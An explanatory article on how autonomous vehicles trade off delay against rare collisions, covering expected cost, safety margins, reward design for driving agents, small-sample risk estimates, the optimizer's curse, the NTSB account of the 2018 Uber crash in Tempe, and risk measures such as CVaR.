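# How autonomous systems weigh rare, severe outcomes and how their safety margins are set

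## What does a machine do when it maximises expected utility, and what is a safety margin?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in a world it can only partly predict. A self-driving car decides how fast to pass a row of parked vehicles, and an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer decides whether to tell the crew to climb. Most of these choices end well whatever the machine does, but a very few end with someone dead. Engineers deal with those few in two main ways. They can include the possible harm in the expected utility, the sum from decision theory that the machine uses to compare its actions, and they can add a safety margin, which is a reserve of distance, time or speed.

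### Outcomes, probabilities and costs

An outcome is one way in which things may turn out after an action. Its probability, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how likely it is if the machine takes that action, and its utility expresses how good it would be. Engineers often turn the scale round and give each outcome a cost, so that lower is better. The expected cost of an action is the average over all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

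expected cost of action *a* = Σ (probability of outcome *o*, given *a*) × (cost of *o*)

The sign Σ means "add up over every outcome". Minimising expected cost is the same thing as maximising expected utility with the sign reversed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Restated as losses, the outcomes are 5 for carrying the umbrella in any weather, 10 for getting wet, and 0 for walking dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella then has an expected loss of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the walker should take it. If the losses were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella and 6 for getting wet, with the same chance of rain, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected loss of 3.6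 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it.

The designer has to decide how much worse a collision is than a delay, for example how many seconds of delay one collision is worth, because expected utility can't be calculated from a ranking alone. The designer can count in seconds, euros or points, since multiplying every penalty by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the machine's choice.

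The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two kinds of argument for maximising expected utility. One is that doing so pays off in the long run. The other rests on representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions must choose as if maximising expected utility. The long-run argument fits a fleet of cars fairly well, because the fleet encounters similar parked vans many thousands of times, but it is a weaker justification to a person hit by one of the cars.

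### Choosing step by step

An autonomous car chooses an action many times a second, and each choice changes the situation in which it makes the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a penalty at each step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

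*Decision Processes*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of Sam, who is either healthy or sick each weekend and chooses to party or relax. When healthy, Sam has a 70 per cent chance of staying healthy after a party and a 95 per cent chance after relaxing. When sick, Sam has a 10 per cent chance of recovering after a party and a 50 per cent chance after relaxing. Sam enjoys partying more than relaxing in both states. With two states and two actions, there are four possible policies. If each weekend counts for 0.8 as much as the one before it, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick.

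When Sam is sick, relaxing falls 10 short of the best possible weekend, and partying falls only 8 short. But the expected total shortfall, including all later weekends, is about 26.2 if Sam relaxes and 28.0 if Sam parties first and then follows the best policy. A car that slows down before it can see any danger similarly trades a small, certain loss now for a better chance of avoiding a state with large losses later.

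A car often cannot tell what state the world is in, because its sensors cannot see through obstacles such as a parked van. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore separates the state (a child is behind the van, or nobody is) from the observation (a van). The machine uses the observation to estimate the probability of each state, then uses those probabilities to calculate the average utility of each action. An agent that chooses the action with the highest average utility is called "risk-neutral". It needs only these probabilities from its sensors, so it has nothing else to rely on when they are wrong.

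### How a planner scores its options

The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses a path and a speed. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes the planner in the trucks of the self-driving company Aurora. Many times per second, the software generates a broad set of possible behaviours, scores or ranks each one, starts to follow the best, and takes in new sensor data. The scores come mainly from recordings of expert human drivers. The software learns a scoring function that makes what those drivers did the most probable behaviour.

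*From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) uses a simple research planner. It generates candidate paths by combining seven accelerations, from hard braking to a brisk pull-away, with three positions in the lane, along up to four routes. It rejects any path that leaves the mapped road or breaks limits such as those on speed, acceleration and curvature, and about 15 candidates per scene remain on average. Each is penalised for collision, for passing within 4 metres of something, for lack of progress and for discomfort, with weights of 100, 10, 1 and 1. The planner calculates the total penalty under several predictions of what the surrounding traffic will do, averages the results by probability, and chooses the lowest-penalty candidate on the route.

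Those weights determine how much collision risk the planner will accept for a given amount of progress. Wang's formula adds one unit for every 50 metres of progress and subtracts 100 for a collision. Clearance and comfort aside, a gain of 50 metres therefore offsets one extra percentage point of collision risk. Hardly anyone would accept that trade-off on a real street, but Wang built the planner to study traffic forecasts on recorded scenes, where nothing can get hurt. Every set of weights implies some such trade-off, whether or not the designer worked it out.

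### The parked van

The example used throughout is a car approaching a parked van that may hide a pedestrian about to step into the road. The car can pass the van at high, medium or low speed. One unit of loss equals one second of delay. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Action | Delay | Probability of collision | Harm if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
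| Medium | 3 | 2 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 |
| Slow | 10 | 0 | none | 10 |

The harm is smaller at medium speed because the impact is weaker. The average favours Fast.

The 2 is an average over fast passes that each count as either 0 or 20,000. Over ten thousand fast passes, the car loses no time and hits an average of one person, for a total of 20,000. Over ten thousand medium passes, it loses 30,000 seconds and hits an average of 0.2 people, for a total of 31,000. The fast passes come out ahead because the calculation treats one pedestrian struck at speed as equal to 20,000 seconds of waiting, about five and a half hours.

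The delays are realistic. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) simulated an automated car squeezing past three large parked recreational vehicles on a street with a 30 km/h limit. The car took 16.8 seconds with no allowance for hidden pedestrians. It took 29.1 seconds when it had to stay slow enough to stop for somebody walking out at 1.6 metres per second, and 76 seconds under extremely pessimistic assumptions. The extra time per parked vehicle was therefore about 4 seconds in the second case and 20 in the third. The collision probabilities in the table have no comparable support. Graubohm and colleagues point out that estimating the remaining risk would require data on how often people step out from hidden places in the area where the car operates.

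### Tails, thresholds, constraints and margins

Suppose the drive to the station usually takes 20 minutes, but on one morning in fifty an accident closes the road and it takes 70. Those rare bad mornings are the tail of the range of journey times. They raise the average by only one minute, but they are when the traveller misses the train. For the car that passes the van fast, the tail is the one pass in ten thousand that ends in a collision.

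A threshold is the value of an estimated risk at which behaviour has to change. If carrying the umbrella loses the walker 5 units of utility and getting wet loses 10, the walker should take it once the chance of rain exceeds one half. With losses of 4 and 6, the threshold is two thirds, which is why a 60 per cent chance of rain justified taking the umbrella in the first case but not in the second. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies two risk thresholds to the same hidden area and derives two maximum speeds from them, one for the path that continues ahead and one for the fallback path that the car keeps ready.

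A constraint is a requirement that an action must meet before it is compared with other actions. A lift's eight-person limit is a constraint because it applies however urgently a ninth person needs to get in. Wang's planner likewise rejects any candidate path that breaks one of its limits, without scoring it.

A safety margin is a reserve beyond what the expected course of events requires. A traveller who allows 15 minutes more than the journey usually takes has a margin that covers roadworks and a slow queue, but not a closed road that adds 50 minutes.

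Margins in a car have the same property, and they are often built into an assumption. Graubohm and colleagues assume that the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared, near the lower end of what ordinary cars achieve. At 30 km/h that gives a stopping distance of 13.7 metres. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs only 12.7 metres, which leaves a margin of one metre. In winter, however, braking can fall below 1 metre per second squared. The same car would then need more than 40 metres, and there would be no margin left.

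A safety margin can also be measured in time. The planner in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) includes time-to-collision in its score, which is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. A score that counted only collisions would rate a near miss the same as a comfortable pass.

### Where caution can enter

If passing the van fast seems wrong, there are three different places at which to intervene.

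**The inputs** are the probabilities and the numerical values assigned to harms. If the chance of a collision in a fast pass is set at 2 in 10,000, the expected cost of Fast rises to 4, and the car slows down because the expected cost of Medium is still 3.1. Doubling the harm of a fast collision to 40,000 instead has the same effect. In both cases, the machine still chooses by the average. Good inputs can be hard to recognise. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 1 per cent happen 1 per cent of the time, and Simeone shows that a predictor can pass this test while ignoring everything it observes. Software that gave every parked van in a city the citywide average risk could be perfectly calibrated, even though it would assign the same risk to a van outside a primary school as to one on an industrial estate.

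**The decision rule** can change while the inputs stay the same. Instead of comparing average costs, the machine could compare only the worst outcomes, which cost 20,000 for Fast, 5,003 for Medium and 10 for Slow. It would then choose Slow however unlikely the collision was. Milder rules include those based on value-at-risk, the cost that outcomes exceed with at most a chosen small probability, and conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

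A designer can set a **separate limit or margin**, which removes some actions from the list without changing the penalties assigned to outcomes or the averaging. A cap of 5 in 100,000 on the probability of a collision, which engineers call a chance constraint, rules out Fast, and Medium has the lowest average penalty of the remaining actions. The cap still depends on the estimated probability, so an estimate that is ten times too low would let Fast back in. A fixed speed limit beside parked vans would not depend on that estimate, but it would also slow the car where nobody could be hiding.

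Where a planner accounts for a risk has practical consequences, even when the risk is the same. According to *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the risk from a hidden area can enter the planner as a cost term, a lower target speed or an added speed limit. The paper uses the speed limit because a cost term spread over a large hidden area can be slow to compute or even unworkable, whereas a speed limit fits into any planner and guarantees that the car slows down at the intended spot.

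Many planners use both a score and a limit. In *Mosaic* (2026), which combines rule-based and learned planners, the software first filters out unsafe paths and then scores the rest. It multiplies each score by a set of safety terms, so a zero in any term reduces the total to zero, regardless of progress or comfort. The collision term is graded, which blurs the distinction between a limit and a penalty. A full overlap with another vehicle scores 0, but a grazing contact scores close to 1 and barely reduces the path's score. According to Bagnell, Aurora's trucks combine a learned ranking with fixed "guardrails", such as never leaving the roadway. Many of these guardrails cover events so rare that the software has few good examples from human drivers to learn from.

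The robotaxi operator Waymo describes, in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an onboard validation layer that verifies the paths produced by a separate driving model. According to Waymo (2026), the layer is an AI-based system and monitors every path the driving software proposes. Such a layer can stop the fast pass beside the van only if its designers have given it a standard that the pass fails.

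## Why do rare disasters get too little weight?

Expected utility weights each disaster in proportion to its probability and severity, so the rule itself doesn't neglect rare ones. But a machine can follow the rule correctly and still neglect a disaster because its designers underestimated the harm or the probability, or left the disaster off the list of outcomes. Changing the decision rule won't correct these errors. For example, a car designed to plan only for the worst possible outcomes will still not plan for a pedestrian stepping into the road if its software assigns that event zero probability.

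### The price of a collision

Researchers train much experimental driving software by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. The penalty for a collision is a negative reward, and its size sets how heavily that harm counts in training.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, it could compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher score.

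They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. This is the point at which

*p* × (score of a successful trip) + (1 − *p*) × (score of a crash) = score of staying parked

where *p* is the chance of success. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. The benchmark is rough, since Knox and colleagues got it by multiplying the crash risk of sober teenagers by 37, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. A gap of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for such errors.

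The same check works on newer rewards. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward and each collision subtracts 0.75. If a crash ended the trip, setting off would score higher on average than staying parked, even with a 57 per cent chance of crashing. Cars in that simulator can continue after a collision, however, so one that hits another vehicle once and still reaches the goal scores 0.25, more than a car that stays parked.

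Researchers have a practical reason to set crash penalties this low. Software that has only begun to learn crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues had instead adjusted the weights by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A penalty chosen that way reflects what made the training work. These penalties come from research, though, and don't show what penalty any commercial operator uses.

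Severity can also be lost when every collision gets the same penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second stretches and gives −5 to any stretch in which the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area. Either event also cuts off all later reward, so the real loss exceeds 5, but a scraped bumper and a pedestrian struck at full speed still get the same score. A penalty for collisions alone leaves out near misses, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several publications whose rewards include them.

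### Clipping

Some training methods limit the size of rewards and penalties. A game-playing program from Google DeepMind clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. As van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, but the program counted it as 1. It therefore learned to collect rewards often, whatever their size. Clipping worked well in many games, but van Hasselt and colleagues warn that it changes the objective and sometimes the resulting behaviour.

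Suppose a designer clips all costs in the parked-van example at 100. The expected cost of Fast falls from 2 to 0.01, and that of Medium from 3.1 to just over 3. A high-speed collision now counts for no more than a medium-speed one. Raising the cost assigned to harm can no longer change the choice, though without clipping any value above 31,000 would.

Designers clip extreme values because they disrupt learning. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained simulated robots to reach a position and stay there, with a penalty on the square of their speed. With the full penalty, training failed and a two-link pendulum stayed balanced for only 0.018 seconds. With a cap on the speed term, it stayed balanced for 5.72 seconds. The part of the software that predicts future reward learns by minimising squared errors,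 so an error 100 times as large counts 10,000 times as much. A few high-speed moments therefore dominated learning, and the cap reduced their influence.

With a collision, however, the few extreme moments are the ones that matter. Zhang and colleagues capped a speed penalty that the task didn't need, since the pendulum did even better without it, at 6.87 seconds. Their result is therefore weak support for capping the penalty for a death.

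Van Hasselt and colleagues avoid clipping by rescaling the numbers while the network learns and reversing the scaling in its output, so a large reward remains large. Their method replaced clipping in the games without reducing overall performance.

### Five thousand clean passes

A correct price is useless if the estimated probability is zero. Suppose the true chance of a collision in a fast pass is 1 in 10,000, and the designer has a record of 5,000 fast passes. The chance that this record contains no collision is

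(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

In 61 per cent of such records the observed rate is zero, so passing fast appears to carry no risk. Another 30 per cent contain one collision, which gives an estimate of 2 in 10,000, twice the true rate. The remaining 9 per cent give even higher estimates. The estimates are unbiased, because on average they equal the true rate, but a designer with only one record will more often than not conclude that there is no risk.

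A more careful designer can use the clean record to rule out high collision rates. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of 5,000 clean passes would be (1 − *p*)^5,000. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. The designer could also use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary collision and one imaginary clean pass to the record and gives an estimate of 1 in 5,002.

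The table applies each method to Fast and Medium, assuming 5,000 clean passes at each speed. Slow costs 10 throughout.

| Collision probability used | Fast | Medium | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, 0 | 0 | 3 | Fast |
| True rates | 2 | 3.1 | Fast |
| Rule of succession, 1 in 5,002 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Practically a tie |
| Upper bound, 3 in 5,000 | 12 | 6 | Medium |

The record is the same in three of the four rows, but the choice still changes. Here the upper bound is six times the true rate for Fast and thirty times the true rate for Medium, so it is not a best guess. A designer who uses it accepts extra caution because the true rate is unknown, and needs less of that caution as the record grows.

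Software that learns from recorded driving has the same shortage of examples. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, address this by having their software revisit high-risk moments more often during training than they occur in traffic. This helps it learn from the dangerous moments in the data, but it can't teach the software about kinds of danger that the data doesn't include.

### Planning for the likeliest future

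By far the most likely result of a fast pass is no collision. A planner that considers only this outcome gives Fast a penalty of 0, no matter how large the penalty for a collision is. Wang's planner avoids this by averaging over several predictions of the traffic, but averaging helps only if at least one prediction includes the danger.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

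| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
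| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software could generate several possible paths for an object, based on its past positions and the usual goals of its class. A vehicle's goal was to follow its lane, while an unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and so lost the evidence that the woman was steadily crossing the road.

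The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. Its designers had not assigned a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. This triggered what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period in which the software held back from braking. Uber had introduced it because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave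 the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began.

The system was designed to brake hard after that second only if braking would prevent the collision altogether. Braking no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

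The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking can be reasonable in a system still under development. But it objected that combining this suppression with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften a collision removed a layer of protection.

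Uber's software left a foreseeable event out of its predictions. Uber's test operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings. After the crash, Uber added crossing the road as a possible goal, kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and removed the suppression. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The NTSB doesn't describe how Uber's planner scored its options, so we can't tell from the crash whether a correct expected-cost calculation would have saved the pedestrian.

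### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when many options are compared, the one with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because the error in its estimate was favourable, and choosing the top option selects for both.

The online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example of three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. If the estimates are of costs instead, the option with the lowest estimate costs 0.85 more than estimated on average.

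Expected disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, but the reduction is less than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changes the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart. At that separation, the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

The underestimate grows with the number of options compared. Wang's planner compares about 15 candidate paths. If all 15 had equal true costs and independent errors of the same size, the lowest estimate would be about 1.7 standard deviations below the true cost. The gap should be smaller in a real planner because the candidates share one set of traffic forecasts, so their errors are partly correlated.

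When accidents are rare, choosing the option with the best record tends to select one with no recorded accidents, even if it is no safer than the others. Suppose a car can choose among three streets, each with a true collision rate of 1 in 10,000 and a record of 5,000 passes. Each street has a 61 per cent chance of having no recorded collisions, but the chance that at least one of the three has none is 94 per cent. If the car estimates risk from these records and takes the street with the best one, it will nearly always estimate the risk as zero.

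Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with what is known about similar options, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If the three streets have had 0, 1 and 1 collisions, their combined rate is 2 in 15,000, and a sensible estimate for the street with no collisions lies between that and zero. The right adjustment depends on how much the streets' true rates differ, which a hierarchical Bayesian analysis also estimates from the data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author's article, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, also used this kind of analysis and had been cited only three times in 20 years.

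### Errors that a whole fleet shares

At the time of the Tempe crash, all of Uber's test cars of that model ran the same system, so any fault in the shared software was present in every car, unlike a human driver's lapse of attention, which affects one car.

Correlated risk can make a large number of collisions more likely without changing the expected number. Take 10,000 fast passes with an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 each. On average there is one collision, and the chance of more than five is about 6 in 10,000. Now suppose that 99 software releases in 100 cause no collisions, while the other causes one on 1 pass in 100. Before anyone knows which kind of release is in use, the expected number is still one. But the chance of more than five collisions is now 1 in 100, and in that case there will be about 100. The expected cost is the same in both situations, because it is calculated as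 if a hundred collisions from one fault were exactly a hundred times as bad as one. A designer who thinks they are worse than that has to include the extra harm in the cost assigned to them.

Shared errors also weaken the evidence. If a fault appears only in rain, 5,000 dry passes can't expose it, however many cars made them, and the bound of 3 in 5,000 holds only for dry roads. According to the NTSB, Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if every trip had tested the same software under the same conditions, 50,000 trips without a death couldn't have ruled out a rate of one death per 17,000 trips.

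Assuming independence is most misleading when a designer multiplies the failure rates of two layers of protection. If the software misses one hazard in 100 and the human operator also misses one in 100, the designer would expect both to miss the same hazard once in 10,000. The Tempe operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where her phone was. If an operator misses 34 hazards in 100 as a result, both layers fail together about once in 300 hazards, even if their failures are independent. They aren't independent, because people become worse at noticing failures as an automated system fails less often, according to research cited by the NTSB.

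Uber had removed other layers of protection. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

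### When the tail takes over the average

Correcting all these errors gives disasters more weight, but the correction can go too far. Suppose a fast pass carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm of 20,000, a 1 in 20,000 chance of 40,000, a 1 in 40,000 chance of 80,000, and so on without end. Each step adds 2 to the expected cost, so the full sum is infinite. After ten steps the total is already 20, twice the cost of Slow, and the tenth step has a probability of only about 1 in 5 million. If the tail for Medium has the same shape, its expected cost is also infinite, and we can no longer use expected cost to tell which is better.

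The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ordinary uncertainty about economic growth can lead to an infinite expected value. Suppose future growth follows a bell curve, but the curve's width has to be estimated from limited data. Averaging over the possible widths gives a new curve with much heavier tails. Weitzman combined this with a standard utility function, in which an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of securing one more unit for the future is then infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". An analyst can get a finite answer by limiting how bad things can become, but the answer may then depend heavily on the chosen limit.

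William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the shape of the tail and people's aversion to risk. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that it makes little sense to treat consumption as infinitely valuable. Once its value has a ceiling, the infinity disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending on prevention than a heavy-tailed one. Weitzman's point about the limit still holds, however, because somebody has to choose the ceiling. Pindyck's ceiling is a form of clipping, like the game-playing program's, but an economist has to defend it as a judgement about value, whereas the program's designers chose theirs to make learning easier.

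A car can hit only so many people, so its expected cost is always finite, but tiny probabilities can still determine what it does. Suppose a designer prices a fatal collision at 20 million and sets its minimum probability at 1 in a million, because no record is long enough to justify a lower figure. Passing a parked van fast then has an expected cost of at least 20, even in an empty car park at night, so the car always passes slowly. Its behaviour depends on the 1 in a million figure, which nobody has measured.

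## How can a decision rule give the worst outcomes more weight?

A designer can make the car more cautious without changing the penalties or probabilities assigned to outcomes, by replacing the average with a rule that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. Such a rule needs a risk measure, a formula that combines an action's possible penalties and their probabilities into one number. The car then takes the action with the lowest number. The average and the worst case are both risk measures.

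### Five measures and the parked van

Here *Z* is the uncertain cost of an action, E is an average weighted by probability, and P is a probability.

| Measure | Formula | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | highest possible value of *Z* | nothing |
| Mean plus variance | E[*Z*] + *c* × E[(*Z* − E[*Z*])²] | *c*, the weight on spread |
| Value-at-risk (VaR) | smallest *z* for which P(*Z* > *z*) ≤ β | β, the tail share |
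| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | average of *Z* over the worst share β of outcomes | β |
| Entropic | λ × ln E[exp(*Z*/λ)] | λ, in units of cost; a lower λ means more caution |

Applied to the van, they give these values:

| Measure and setting | Fast | Medium | Slow | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 3.1 | 10 | Fast |
| Worst case | 20,000 | 5,003 | 10 | Slow |
| Mean plus variance, *c* = 0.001 | 42 | 3.6 | 10 | Medium |
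| VaR, β = 0.001 | 0 | 3 | 10 | Fast |
| CVaR, β = 0.05 | 40 | 5 | 10 | Medium |
| CVaR, β = 0.001 | 2,000 | 103 | 10 | Slow |
| Entropic, λ = 10,000 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 10 | Medium |
| Entropic, λ = 1,000 | 10,790 | 5.9 | 10 | Medium |
| Entropic, λ = 500 | 15,395 | 185 | 10 | Slow |

The one real advantage of judging options by their worst case is that it requires no probabilities, only a list of what can happen, as Rockafellar (2007) points out in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*. The drawback is that it may leave no acceptable option. For example, no building can withstand every conceivable earthquake.

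Mean plus variance goes back to Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios. *Optimization of Risk Measures* notes that it adds two quantities in different units, here seconds and squared seconds. If somebody converts the van's costs to minutes without adjusting *c*, the car switches from Medium to Fast.

VaR at β = 0.001 still favours Fast. The collision is less likely than β, so it counts for nothing, and it would count for nothing if it cost 20 billion. Simeone shows why: choosing by VaR amounts to planning for the worst case within a set of situations that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − β. Beside the van, that set can leave out the pedestrian. A designer who wants VaR to register the collision has to set β below 1 in 10,000, and so has to know roughly how likely the collision is. At that point the value for Fast jumps from 0 to 20,000. (Requiring VaR to stay below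 a limit is the same thing as imposing a chance constraint.)

The entropic measure has the opposite problem, because it can be very sensitive to its setting, λ. The car goes fast if λ is above about 24,000, at medium speed if λ is between about 830 and 24,000, and slowly below that. Halving λ from 1,000 to 500 raises the value for Medium from 5.9 to 185, because exp(5,000/λ) grows from 148 to about 22,000. With CVaR, halving β can at most double the value of an action whose costs are never negative. It is hard to see how a designer would defend setting λ to 500 rather than 1,000, since it has so little everyday meaning.

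### How CVaR works

"The average over the worst 5 per cent" is ambiguous when many outcomes have the same cost. For a fast pass at β = 0.05, VaR is 0. Averaging only the costs above 0 gives 20,000, and averaging all costs of 0 or more gives 2. Rockafellar's definition includes only enough of the zero-cost passes to make up the 5 per cent. The 0.01 per cent of passes that end in a collision are averaged with another 4.99 per cent that end well, which gives (0.0001 × 20,000) / 0.05 = 40.

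Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids sorting the outcomes:

CVaR = minimum over *t* of { *t* + (1/β) × E[max(0, *Z* − *t*)] }

The number *t* is a trial threshold. Raising it by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(*Z* > *t*)/β from the second. The total falls as long as the chance of exceeding *t* is greater than β, so it reaches its minimum where that chance falls to β. This value of *t* is the VaR, so one calculation gives both measures. For Fast at β = 0.05, *t* = 0 gives 0 + 20 × 2 = 40, whereas *t* = 100 gives 139.8.

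A computer can then search for the best action and the best *t* at the same time. If the possible futures are a finite list of samples and losses depend linearly on the decision, the search becomes a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly even when it is large. Rockafellar and Uryasev developed the method for investors and proved that when losses follow a bell curve, minimising CVaR, VaR or variance leads to the same portfolio, provided the investor's minimum return is a binding requirement. The choice of measure matters when losses are lopsided, as they are beside the van.

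An equivalent definition of CVaR shows more clearly what it protects against. CVaR is the highest average loss an opponent could cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if no probability can be multiplied by more than 1/β and they must still add up to 1. At β = 0.05 the limit is a factor of 20, so the opponent raises the chance of a fast collision from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. With a loss of 20,000 for a fast collision, the average is again 40. At β = 0.001 the chance becomes 1 in 10 and the average is 2,000.

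So a car that uses CVaR at 0.05 behaves as if its collision estimates might be 20 times too low. This is useful because such estimates are easily wrong, but it gives no protection when the estimate is zero, since multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero. If the car takes a record of 5,000 clean passes at face value, Fast has a CVaR of 0 at every β.

The same reading explains where the car's choice changes. As long as β is larger than the collision probabilities, Fast has a CVaR of 2/β and Medium has 3 + 0.1/β. These are equal at β ≈ 0.63, which corresponds to multiplying the collision probabilities by about 1.6. Medium and Slow are equal at β ≈ 0.014, which corresponds to multiplying them by about 70. The car passes at medium speed for any β between these two values, so the designer doesn't need to defend an exact figure.

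In this example, CVaR at 0.05 also leads to the same choice as an ordinary average with the penalty for every collision made 20 times larger. A cautious rule and a larger penalty can't be told apart when each action has only two possible outcomes, but they differ in more complicated cases.

### What should a risk measure satisfy?

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argued that the risk measures robots use should have the same four properties and two more. In the table, *R* is the risk measure, and *Z* and *Z′* are two uncertain costs. The last two rows are the properties added for robots.

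| Axiom | Requirement | Measures above that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if *Z* is never higher than *Z′*, then *R*(*Z*) ≤ *R*(*Z′*) | mean plus variance |
| Translation invariance | a certain extra cost *k* adds exactly *k* to *R* | none |
| Positive homogeneity | multiplying all costs by *k* ≥ 0 multiplies *R* by *k* | mean plus variance, entropic |
| Subadditivity | *R*(*Z* + *Z′*) ≤ *R*(*Z*) + *R*(*Z′*) | VaR, mean plus variance, entropic |
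| Comonotone additivity | the two sides are equal if *Z* and *Z′* always rise and fall together | mean plus variance, entropic |
| Law invariance | the same costs with the same probabilities have the same *R* | none |

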